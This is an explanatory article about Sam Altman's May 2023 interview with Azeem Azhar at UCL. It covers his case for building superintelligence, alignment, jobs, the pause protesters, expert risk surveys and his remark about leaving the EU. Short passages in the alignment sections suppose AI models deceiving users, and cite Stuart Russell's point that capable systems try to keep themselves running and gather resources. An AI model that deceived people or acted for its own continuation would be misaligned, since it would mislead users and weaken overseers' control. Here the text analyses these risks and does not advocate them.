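# Azeem Azhar's interview with Sam Altman at University College London, May 2023

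## The event at University College London and its record

On 24 May 2023 the writer Azeem Azhar interviewed Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, on stage at University College London (UCL). They discussed the benefits and dangers of advanced AI, how governments should regulate it, and how it might mislead people. Outside, a handful of protesters called on OpenAI to stop building advanced AI systems. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was then six months old, and the European Union (EU) was still drafting its law on AI. Altman was partway through a tour on which he met heads of government between public talks. Much of the press attention afterwards went to his off-stage remark that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU. Some reports of the day combined remarks he made in different places to different people.

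### Why Altman was in London

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the chatbot had 100 million users about two months later, as Rappler (2023) reported. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write and answer questions in ordinary language. At the time of the interview, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023.

On 16 May, eight days before he arrived in London, Altman testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The hearing was titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023). According to a summary that TIME ran with Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023), he advocated a government agency that would license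 the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards".

Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (2023), a report for Fortune, lists Rio, Lagos, Berlin and Tokyo among the stops on Altman's tour, and entrepreneurs, developers and students among the people he wanted to talk to. Before the tour reached London, Altman had met the prime ministers of Spain and Poland, Pedro Sánchez and Mateusz Morawiecki, as well as Emmanuel Macron, the president of France. The day after the UCL event, he spoke in Munich, where a 1,100-seat auditorium sold out in under half an hour, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023).

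In Paris on 26 May, Altman said he was making the trip to get out of the "Bay Area tech bubble" and hear how people used the technology and what worried them. The Verge's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* suggested that he was travelling to calm fears about AI and get ahead of the debate over regulating it. Both explanations can be true, since Kahn noted that Altman had made similar world trips before ChatGPT took off, which supports his account, while his schedule included four European leaders, which supports The Verge's.

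Azhar was more a technology commentator than a news reporter. His book *Exponential: Order and Chaos in an Age of Accelerating Technology* came out in 2022, according to a biography from the festival SXSW London. He also ran a podcast, Exponential View, on which he had interviewed Altman in 2020. He re-released that episode in spring 2023 as one of *Azeem's Picks*.

### Terms used on the day

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans. The reporters at UCL did not distinguish between them. The Verge treated the terms as synonyms, and Perrigo explained AGI to his readers as a hypothetical superintelligent AI. Altman spoke of someone building a superintelligence, "however you want to define that", and did not elaborate.

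Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend and not what they don't. The Verge explained it in nearly those words. Kahn used the term more narrowly, to mean finding a way to keep a future superintelligent system from harming human civilisation. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is already a small failure of alignment in the broad sense, but nobody will know whether alignment in Kahn's sense has worked until much more powerful systems exist.

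### The day itself

The talk was on a Wednesday, in a basement auditorium with 985 seats. Kahn described a line that ran out of the door, up several flights of stairs and most of the way down a city block, inching past half a dozen young men with signs. The Verge reported that people in the line stood in the sunshine and gossiped about OpenAI and their experience with ChatGPT. Some never got in, and Perrigo found the protesters chatting with them outside the full hall.

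Kahn, Perrigo and The Verge give no starting time. But TIME published Perrigo's report at 7.15 p.m. London time, and Fortune published Kahn's about half an hour later, so the talk was presumably over by early evening.

Azhar interviewed Altman first. A photograph in The Verge shows the two of them sitting on steps on the stage under a large spotlight. A panel followed. According to Rohini Bhonsle-Allemand's short magazine article *Is AI a cause for concern?*, its members were Margaret McCabe, founder and group chief executive of the debating organisation Debate Mate; David Barber, director of the UCL Centre for Artificial Intelligence; and Yvonne Rogers, director of the UCL Interaction Centre, which studies how people and computers work together. Kahn, Perrigo and The Verge do not quote any of the panellists.

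Kahn recorded two lighter exchanges, probably with members of the audience, though he does not identify the questioners. One person asked what Altman had learned from his mentors. Altman said Elon Musk had shown him that hard research and hard technology are not things to shy away from. Another asked whether AI could help people settle Mars. "I have no desire to go live on Mars, it sounds horrible," Altman said, though he was happy for others to go. He thought robots should go first and make the planet more habitable. He also compared teachers' worries about ChatGPT to an earlier generation's worries about the calculator.

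When the talk ended, admirers crowded around Altman for selfies and for advice on how a startup can build a "moat" (a lasting advantage over its competitors). Kahn, who was in the crowd with other journalists, heard one of them ask an OpenAI press officer whether this was normal. The press officer said it had been like this almost everywhere on the trip.

Altman made the remark about leaving the EU while answering reporters' questions away from the stage. He also told Perrigo that OpenAI would begin speaking publicly about wealth redistribution in 2024, when a five-year study of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whatever their means) was due to finish. He then spoke briefly with the protesters outside. Alistair Stewart, a UCL master's student who had helped organise the protest, told The Verge that the conversation lasted a minute or so.

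From UCL, Altman went to meet the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, within a few hours of talking about AI safety with students on a pavement. Kahn called the meeting a dinner, and The National (2023) also placed it on Wednesday evening. Also present were the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, and the heads of two of OpenAI's main competitors, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival. The three executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government body with an initial £100 million to advance Britain's AI capability and AI safety.

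### How good the record is

Searches have turned up no video or full transcript of the UCL event, although someone may well have filmed it. The available accounts are therefore journalists' reports, which quote Altman's answers far more than Azhar's questions. Neither Kahn nor Perrigo mentions Azhar, and Perrigo refers only to "an on-stage interview". The Verge names him and paraphrases one of his remarks, a suggestion that an AI system might phone someone in an artificial voice and talk them into something.

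This limits what anyone can conclude about Azhar as an interviewer. Altman may have been answering a pointed question when he seems to have chosen the subject himself, and reporters may have left out challenges to his claims.

Altman's exact words are also slightly uncertain. Kahn and The Verge's reporter were both in the room, but they quote his comparison of superintelligence with nuclear material differently. In Kahn's version, he begins "We should treat this" and speaks of "the biggest scale systems". In The Verge's, he begins "I'd like to make sure we treat this" and speaks of "megascale systems". The Verge's version is probably closer to what he said, because it keeps the hesitations of speech and the more unusual adjective. The meaning is nearly the same in both, but the difference matters for any argument that relies on his exact phrasing.

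Bhonsle-Allemand's article adds little independent evidence of what was said. Her quotations on the cost of intelligence and energy, on European and American regulation, and on the "trajectory" of AI match The Verge's almost word for word, and she most likely took them from there. The Verge doesn't include her quotation of Altman's view that "the real solution is to educate people about what's happening", but it is believable because Kahn heard him make much the same point about disinformation. The only support for her list of panellists is that Perrigo also mentions a panel.

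The exchange with the protesters has the weakest support. Stewart described it to The Verge, and Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student who was also protesting, described it to Perrigo. Neither reporter claims to have overheard it. The account of what Altman said therefore comes from two of his critics, who summarized it from memory shortly afterwards.

Later coverage confused these settings. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations* reported that Altman promised to "try to comply" with the EU's law during the panel. Perrigo attributes the same words to a conversation on the sidelines and separately identifies what Altman said on stage. His version deserves more trust because he reported from the event and carefully distinguished the two settings. The distinction matters because answering a reporter's question about a draft law is different from choosing to deliver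 a message to a full hall.

*A conversation with OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman*, published by an attendee who writes as adnanelhb (2023), suggests what is missing from the London record. It contains selected questions and answers from the Paris stop, transcribed with OpenAI's speech-recognition tool Whisper. Altman also made the calculator comparison in Paris, where he argued that mathematics teachers who had once banned calculators did better to allow them and then expect more of their students. Kahn's report from London has only the comparison. Altman evidently repeated himself from city to city, so the Paris text is a reasonable guide to what he meant in London, though it cannot establish what he said there. The attendee's motive for publishing was that headlines made Altman's positions look inconsistent, while the full answers, he wrote, were "a little bit more nuanced than that".

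### The other London talk

Altman gave a second talk in London that week, at the Londoner hotel, for the Oxford Guild Business Society. Abbas Kazmi, the society's chairman, moderated it. The investor Eze Vidra attended and published his notes in VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London* (2023), where he dates his photograph of Altman and Kazmi to 23 May. Kazmi's announcement, Locals' *In Conversation with Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI* (2023), gives the date as Wednesday 24 May, starting at noon, which would put both talks on the same day.

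Neither source settles the date, because organisers sometimes move events after announcing them and bloggers sometimes get dates wrong. Altman's timetable slightly favours the 24th. He had met Macron before he came to UCL, and his host in Paris said on the 26th that the meeting had been "a few days ago". That probably means the 22nd or 23rd, which would leave less time for a talk at a London hotel on the 23rd. A talk at noon would also have left him the afternoon for UCL. This inference rests on a loose phrase, however, so the date remains uncertain.

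At both talks, Altman predicted that AI would reduce inequality and imagined a future with very many AI systems at work instead of a single giant one. At the hotel he also spoke about paying artists when a model produces pictures inspired by their work, and about why OpenAI was no longer as open as its name suggests. Vidra's notes are nearly all paraphrase and are evidence only for the hotel talk.

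At least one outlet seems to have confused the events. Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023), which relayed a Guardian story two weeks later, placed the protest at the Oxford society's talk. Kahn, Perrigo and The Verge described protesters at UCL, and Perrigo photographed them there. There may have been a second protest at the hotel, but Vidra mentions none. More likely, the outlet confused Futerman's university with the business society's name.

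A clip of Azhar and Altman in conversation may come from Azhar's later television series and podcast with Bloomberg Originals, where Altman was also a guest, rather than from the UCL event. Azhar announced the show, which started on 6 September 2023, in *Introducing Exponentially with Azeem Azhar*.

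## Altman's case for building superintelligence and the protesters' case for a pause

Altman told the UCL audience that people were right to worry about AI, but that he expected its benefits to far outweigh its harms. He gave four main reasons: superintelligence would take the form of many tools, researchers could align it, cheap intelligence would help poor people most, and there would be more jobs in the end. The protesters outside accepted more of this than their signs suggested. Stewart told The Verge that he didn't necessarily think Altman's picture of a prosperous future was wrong, but he objected to gambling on it.

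### Many tools instead of one system

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman as having once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At UCL he explained why he had become more hopeful. According to Kahn, he used to think that OpenAI would build "this one, extremely capable system", which he agreed would be very dangerous. He now expected steadily more powerful tools, with "billions of copies, trillions of copies being used in the world", each helping someone get more done. Superintelligence would come partly from the biggest neural network and partly from all the science people did with these tools. According to VC Cafe, he compared this at the hotel talk with human society, in which billions of people each have some intelligence and together keep everything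 going.

This argument has some merit. If one system controls everything, its developers have to get it right the first time. A mistake by one tool among many does limited damage, and people can notice and fix it.

But the argument works only if the tools fail separately, and copies of one model don't. They share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves, so they all share the same flaws. If a model tends to deceive users in some rare situation, and a billion copies are running, that situation will come up somewhere every day. Many tools would be safer if they came from developers using different methods, or if each had narrow permissions and could not coordinate with the rest. Altman mentioned neither condition in the remarks that reporters quoted. He also said that superintelligence would be "not just" the biggest network, which means that the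 biggest network would still exist and still pose whatever danger he used to see in it.

Things could also go wrong even if every tool does what its user wants. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call this possibility "gradual disempowerment". In work cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they attribute the risk to "complex interactions between multiple societal systems", each slipping away from human control. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors had, and a government might do the same with its officials. Each decision could be sensible on its own, but together they could leave people with little say over how their society runs.

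In 2023 Altman had offered the number of AI tools as a reassurance, but by 2026 he also saw it as a reason why no company could make AI safe by aligning its own models. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) is the transcript of an April 2026 conversation about the company's new policy blueprint for superintelligence. In it, Altman said that early safety researchers had expected a tiny number of AIs and thought aligning those few would be enough. He called the picture with many AIs "more stable, but more complex". He said that even if the leading companies could keep their own models from helping hackers, open-source models with the same skills would soon follow. He also said that someone would eventually use a model to develop a pathogen. He wanted society to prepare defences, such as systems for detecting outbreaks and AI that secures old software.

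### Whether alignment is solvable

Altman said that OpenAI had published many ideas about how to align superintelligent systems, and that he believed this was "a technically solvable problem". He said he was more confident of this than he had been a few years earlier. According to The Verge, he acknowledged that some paths would be "not very good" but said he was "pretty happy" with the current one.

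Altman's quoted remarks address only whether the problem can be solved. His optimism is justified only if three other conditions are also met. Researchers must find a solution before anyone builds a system dangerous enough to need it, every leading developer must then use it, and someone must be able to tell a real solution from one that only looks like it works.

In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 57% of the machine-learning researchers asked about a version of the problem rated it harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 14% rated it easier. In this version, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a system can affect *n* things but its goal depends on only *k* of them. It will often push the others to extremes if that helps with the goal, and people may care a great deal about one of those others. Russell adds that a capable system will try to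 keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it finish its task.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey that repeated the question and again got 57%. Only 20% of respondents thought it likely that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a choice, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to check an alignment method by asking the system about its motives. These results don't contradict Altman, since a harder problem may still be solvable, but the field did not share his confidence.

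In the conversation that OpenAI published in April 2026, nearly three years after the UCL talk, Altman still regarded alignment as unfinished work. He said that building defences across society did not "get us off the hook" on it. OpenAI researcher Adrien Ecoffet said incidents could happen "in spite of our safety testing". He described a proposal for companies to report even near misses to a shared database, as the aviation industry does, so that each could learn from the others' failures.

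### Cheap intelligence, wealth and jobs

Altman began his economic argument with the costs of intelligence and energy, which he called the world's two "limiting reagents". In chemistry, a limiting reagent is the ingredient that runs out first and so limits how much a reaction can produce. He said that making intelligence and energy dramatically cheaper would help poor people more than rich people. Kahn reported that Altman also hoped AI would "bring the missing productivity gains of the last few decades back".

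The argument is plausible for people as customers. A rich person can already pay for a good doctor, lawyer or tutor, so a nearly free one makes more difference to somebody who has none. But most people also earn their living by selling some kind of intelligence, and they lose when its price falls. A translator, for example, might get cheap medical advice but lose their livelihood. So poverty could shrink while the gap widened between those who own AI systems and those who used to do the work.

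Altman seems to have recognized at least part of this. He told the same audience that "we'll have to think about distribution of wealth differently than we do today", according to Perrigo. In the 2026 conversation, he added that if computing power stays scarce, "the richest people in the richest companies" will bid up its price. Cheap intelligence therefore helps poor people most only if there is enough of it to stay cheap, and Altman proposed building much more computing power.

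Researchers have been more worried than Altman about inequality. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 71% of 1,345 respondents said that AI worsening economic inequality over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a poll in several rounds, of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged inequality and unemployment to be one of five risks with a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Losses of over $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, which is a fairly low bar. These are experts' expectations, not employment figures, so they can't show whether Altman's prediction has started to fail.

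Altman predicted "way more jobs on the other side of this technological revolution". At the hotel he said that AI was automating tasks and not yet whole jobs, but that in the long run many current jobs would disappear, and faster than in earlier revolutions. Both statements can be true if new jobs outnumber the lost ones, as they have in the past. But earlier machines left plenty of work that only people could do, and superintelligence, by definition, would be far better than people at most cognitive work. Many of the remaining jobs might be ones where customers want a human being. In the 2026 conversation, one of Altman's colleagues suggested nursing and teaching as examples.

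Expert forecasts of when this might happen are hard to use. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when this would be true of every *occupation*. The questions are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

By April 2026, Altman was preparing for a future with less work for people. He discussed how to raise taxes when AI does "most of the intellectual work in the world" and expected governments to need new kinds of unemployment assistance, but allowed that "maybe no change at all is required". His 2023 prediction had no date, so it could still come true after a long period of job losses.

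The April 2026 blueprint proposes the kind of wealth redistribution measures that Altman had told Perrigo to expect from 2024, including benefits that workers keep when they change employers, a tax system suited to an economy with less human labour, and possibly a 32-hour week. One of the OpenAI speakers wanted some of these measures to begin only if AI disrupted the economy, because the measures would themselves be disruptive. Altman also said he would rather give people access to computing power than a monthly payment, although the company had been studying universal basic income when he spoke to Perrigo. He presented all of this as early ideas for debate.

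### The protesters' arguments

The protesters carried signs reading "don't build AGI" and "our future, our choice". Stewart told Kahn that they wanted a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment". Two months earlier, thousands of people, including Musk, had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause. Stewart's group was separate from Pause AI, which had begun picketing Google DeepMind's London offices that week, but the two shared many aims. Stewart hoped that public concern would push politicians to regulate.

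Futerman told The Verge that OpenAI should stop even if Altman was "selling a grift", because the systems he was hyping already did enough harm to justify stopping them. If Altman really was building general intelligence, Futerman said, the dangers were "far, far, far bigger".

The first half of this is weaker than it looks, because a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would leave GPT-4 in use. The present harms Stewart listed, including bias, misinformation and damage to jobs, would continue. They are a better argument for a different demand, that existing products be regulated or withdrawn. The second half assumes that if Altman is right about how capable AI will become, he is wrong about alignment. He might be right about both, or wrong about both. The dilemma is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the danger because Altman might be exaggerating, but it doesn't show that stopping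 is better than continuing carefully.

Futerman's demand for public choice doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. "It is our future and we should have a choice over it," he told Perrigo, and he objected to "multimillionaires from Silicon Valley with a messiah complex" making the decision. Even if Altman were right about everything, he would still be deciding for people who never chose him. The demand doesn't by itself support a pause, since the public might choose to go ahead. In 2026 Altman accepted part of the point, saying that democratising AI meant giving people a voice in its direction as well as access to it. But he also said people needed to use the products before they could have an informed opinion, which means the public would have its say after the company had built them.

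Stewart argued that there was "too much uncertainty" to leave things to chance. To make this more exact, let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without a pause, *q* the chance with one, *L* the loss if it happens, and *C* the harm from delay, including the wait for medicines and growth. A pause is worth it if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is human extinction, even a small reduction in risk could justify a long delay. But a pause may not reduce the risk if other developers carry on, or if researchers can't make progress on alignment without stronger models.

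### The survey behind the 48% figure

Stewart supported his case with a recent survey in which, he said, 48% of AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or other grave threats from advanced AI. Kahn doesn't name the survey, but the figure matches a result from one that AI Impacts ran between June and August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied.

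AI Impacts told survey respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then asked them to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Stewart correctly quoted the finding that 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. But the median answer was 5%, and a quarter of respondents put it at zero. On average, respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined 50% and the two bad ones 31%.

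More direct questions about extinction gave inconsistent results. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10% for this happening because humans could not control AI. The second possibility is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. A different group of around 150 people answered each question. AI Impacts suggested that noise or a common error of judgement could explain the gap, and either would make the figures rough.

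The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. The comparable results were:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | 14% | 9% |

So the figure Stewart cited fell by ten percentage points within about a year, although between 41% and 51% of respondents still gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance when asked about it directly. Futerman told Perrigo that very many people who think current systems are on track for AGI also think a bad future is more likely than a good one. Some do, but 68% of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad.

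The same survey asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. Only 5% chose "much slower", the closest option to a pause, while 30% chose "somewhat slower" and 39% wanted faster progress. Many of these researchers took the risk of extinction seriously and still didn't want to stop, so the survey supports Stewart's premise much better than his conclusion.

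Some people also doubt the survey itself. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly convincing answer to the common suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%.

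It is less clear whether these researchers can forecast this well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to core ideas in AI safety. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting. They cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, compared with 3% among AI experts. The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction is common in the field, but they don't reliably establish any particular value of *p* or measure how much a pause would reduce it.

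### Altman's conversation with the protesters

After the talk, Altman went outside and answered the protesters. Stewart recalled that they discussed OpenAI's approach of developing stronger systems and safeguards together. He told The Verge that he left "slightly more worried than I was before" because he didn't know what made Altman think it would work. Futerman recalled to Perrigo that Altman had said he understood their concerns, that safety and capabilities "can't be separated from each other", that OpenAI was not a player in the AI race, and that he didn't think anyone could stop the development of AI.

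The Guardian's reporter probably heard the exchange, since the account, which Business Insider relayed, quotes both sides directly and includes a comment Altman made to the reporter afterwards. One student told Altman to stop trying to build AGI and work on making AI systems safe, since both of them thought AGI could be dangerous. Altman replied, "I think a race towards AGI is a bad thing". He said a lack of safety progress was bad too, but that safety could only come through "capability progress", meaning that researchers had to build stronger systems to understand them. A sign in this account, "stop the AGI suicide race", is almost identical to one Perrigo saw at UCL, so this was probably the same conversation. If so, it confirms the main point of Futerman's recollection. Futerman is still the only source for Altman's denial that OpenAI was racing and his claim that nobody could stop AI.

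Altman's point about capabilities is a serious objection to a pause, because researchers can't study how a system fails before it exists, and some safety methods use capable models to check other models. But this shows only that safety research needs some capable systems. In May 2023, GPT-4 was two months old and nobody fully understood it, so researchers could have studied it for years without anything stronger. Altman would have needed to show that they were running out of things to learn from existing models, and he doesn't argue that in any of the accounts.

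Altman's denial about racing fits badly with what he said in 2026 when explaining how society could prepare for AI-made pathogens. He said that OpenAI gets "a time advantage" from its safety work "as long as we stay at the frontier". To stay there, OpenAI has to keep up with its competitors, whether or not it wants to race.

Whether anyone can stop the development of superintelligence depends mostly on governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that a halt would need the cooperation of "all relevant companies and governments", and proposes a treaty to secure it. Altman wanted global rules that would treat systems that might become superintelligent at least as seriously as nuclear material. If countries could agree on and enforce those rules, they could presumably enforce a pause too, so his pessimism about stopping AI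 is hard to reconcile with his hopes for regulating it.

The protests have grown since. In February 2026 a march in London went from OpenAI's offices to those of Meta and Google DeepMind. A participant estimated in the post *thoughts on the pause ai protest* that about 300 people came, compared with the half-dozen at UCL. The request on one placard was that developers not build AGI "until there's expert consensus it won't cause human extinction". This condition differs somewhat from Stewart's, because experts could wrongly agree that a system was safe, or still disagree long after someone had solved alignment.

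## How Altman wanted AI regulated, and his remark about leaving the EU

At UCL Altman asked for light regulation of existing AI and strict regulation of the AI that might come. He said he wanted "something between the traditional European approach and the traditional U.S. approach", as Perrigo reported. American regulators have traditionally left new technologies alone at first, while European ones have tended to write rules early. The phrase is vague, since almost any law would fit it. In Munich that week, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023), he said that regulators should usually wait and see, but that AI was an area "where we should be proactive".

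Altman stressed that too many rules could hurt smaller companies and the open-source movement, whose developers release models for anyone to download and modify. He said stopping that movement would be "a real shame", although Kahn also heard him acknowledge that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models. He wanted "some global rules" for superintelligence and thought governments should treat the largest systems at least as seriously as nuclear material.

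### OpenAI's note on superintelligence

Altman had taken much the same position in writing two days earlier, with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's short note *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. The new authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies could voluntarily adopt some of these rules first, and individual countries could then make them law.

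The three also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments might set up one project for them all to join, or the developers might agree to limit how fast AI's capabilities could grow each year.

Systems below the threshold would not need licences or audits of this kind. The note puts existing systems below it, on the grounds that their risks seem "commensurate with other Internet technologies". This explains how Altman could ask the US Senate for a licensing agency and then complain about the EU's law a week later, since he wanted licences for future systems and the EU was about to regulate GPT-4.

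The nuclear comparison works better for the hardware than for the models. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal it in a container, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Training a very large model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Altman and his colleagues therefore suggested tracking computing power and energy use. But they wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, so a threshold based on resources would catch fewer dangerous projects over time unless the authority kept lowering it.

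They rejected a halt because it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. The authority they proposed would also need a good deal of surveillance to find every project above the threshold.

### Whether the proposal was a distraction

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argued that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future". She wanted lawmakers to deal with faulty predictive policing, racially biased facial recognition and misinformation. The Verge quoted her in its report on the UCL talk, but she had made the comment the week before.

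OpenAI's note partly answers West's objection with the line "we must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too". It includes no detail on how to do this, beyond suggesting that society's likely approaches seem appropriate, so West could fairly reply that all the detailed proposals concern systems nobody has built. But her objection also predicts that talk of superintelligence will distract lawmakers, and in Brussels that prediction looked wrong. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were adding duties for existing chatbots to their draft that month. Altman may still have wanted to distract them, but he evidently hadn't succeeded.

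On the day Altman spoke in Munich, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson made a harsher charge in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*. She read the exemption from licences and audits as a demand that nobody check whether AI companies follow good practice or hire qualified people. She also thought that heavy rules near the frontier would suit OpenAI, which was ahead of its rivals and could comply more easily.

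Joshua Wöhle challenged Bryson on LinkedIn over whether asking for government regulation could be anti-government. She partly conceded the point, now calling the position "only anti liberal democracy" because it asked governments to help a company corner a market without asking them to ensure its products were safe.

She reads the exemption too broadly. The note rules out "the kind of regulation we describe here" for smaller models, which leaves consumer protection and privacy law in place, and the licences it mentions are for AI projects, not for staff. Her point about competition is stronger, because a big company can spread the cost of audits over far more customers. But the threshold was above GPT-4, so rivals could have caught up with OpenAI's best product without a licence, and OpenAI might well have been the first company to need one.

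### The AI Act in May 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its draft sorted AI mainly by what people used it for. Certain uses in employment and education, such as ranking job applicants or grading exams, would be "high-risk". Perrigo (2023) explained in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that systems for these uses would have to meet strict requirements, including transparency, traceability and human oversight.

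GPT-4 fitted this scheme badly because it has no single use. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. Lawmakers could call the model itself high-risk because of what someone might do with it, or they could put the duties on whoever turned it into a hiring tool. Microsoft and Google argued that the duties should fall on the company with the high-risk product. That company knows how it will use the model, but only OpenAI knows what went into GPT-4's training and can retrain it, so a small firm could be legally responsible for faults it could neither see nor fix.

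Parliament responded with separate duties for developers of "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. The text that MEPs approved on 14 June 2023 required these developers to assess risks, prevent their models from generating illegal content, and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Reuters reported that lawmakers had drawn up the provisions on generative tools only weeks before a crucial vote. Some lawmakers had first wanted to ban copyrighted training material.

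When Altman spoke in London, Parliament's negotiators had agreed on a draft but still had to reach a deal with the Commission and the member states, so nobody could yet say which duties OpenAI would face. Perrigo wrote that GPT-4 might still count as high-risk under the wording at the time.

### The remark and its reversal

Offstage, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft and that its main concern was the high-risk category. "Either we'll be able to solve those requirements or not," he said. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He added that OpenAI would try, "but there are technical limits to what's possible". He called the law "not inherently flawed", but thought its details mattered a great deal.

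Perrigo published these words in TIME that evening. AFP (2023) credited TIME with the story and also reported that Altman spoke to reporters. Like ITPro, *Exclusive-AI rules 'cannot be bargained', EU's Breton says after OpenAI CEO threat* (Foo, 2023) was vague about the setting, referring to comments "at a conference".

The Financial Times ran a similar quotation the next day. In the Associated Press's version, carried by Courthouse News, Altman said OpenAI "will try to comply, but if we can't comply we will cease operating". DW, quoting the same newspaper, has "cease operations". In every version, Altman said OpenAI would stop operating only if it couldn't comply, a condition mostly omitted from the headlines about a threat to quit Europe.

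Also on 24 May, Altman told Reuters that the current draft "would be over-regulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back". Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, replied in a tweet on 25 May. He linked to the Financial Times article and wrote that there was "no point in attempting blackmail". Breton objected to the claim that Europe was holding up the rollout of generative AI, a claim that does not appear in any of the quotations from Altman. He told Foo that the rules protected citizens and that "this cannot be bargained". Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian MEP who was leading work on the law, said he didn't see "any dilution happening anytime soon" and invited Altman to put his concerns to Parliament.

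On Friday 26 May, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to continue operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave". The Japan Times (2023) reported that he and Breton met in person about a month later and agreed they were aligned on regulation.

### A threat or a technical limit?

The Decoder (2023) wrote that Altman was "just stating the obvious", though in words that people could take as a threat. A company that can't meet a country's laws has to stop operating there. Italy's data regulator had shut ChatGPT down in March over privacy, and the service returned after OpenAI put new privacy measures in place. That episode makes the remark sound less dramatic, but it also suggests that OpenAI could meet a regulator's demands fairly quickly when it had to.

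Under a strict reading, the high-risk duties on traceability or oversight might have been technically impossible to meet, because nobody could fully explain why GPT-4 gave a particular answer and OpenAI couldn't foresee everything that millions of users would do with it. A company might dislike the duty to disclose copyrighted training material for legal or commercial reasons, or might not have kept good enough records, but no technical limit prevents disclosure. In the published quotations, Altman doesn't name any requirement that OpenAI couldn't meet.

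His comment to Reuters also sounds more like bargaining. Someone can think a law is "over-regulating" and still be able to comply with it. He made the comment while the text could still change, and he said he expected lawmakers to soften it. Two people told Reuters that he had also cancelled a visit to Brussels, where he could have raised specific problems with the people writing the law. He told Perrigo that he had already met EU regulators during the tour.

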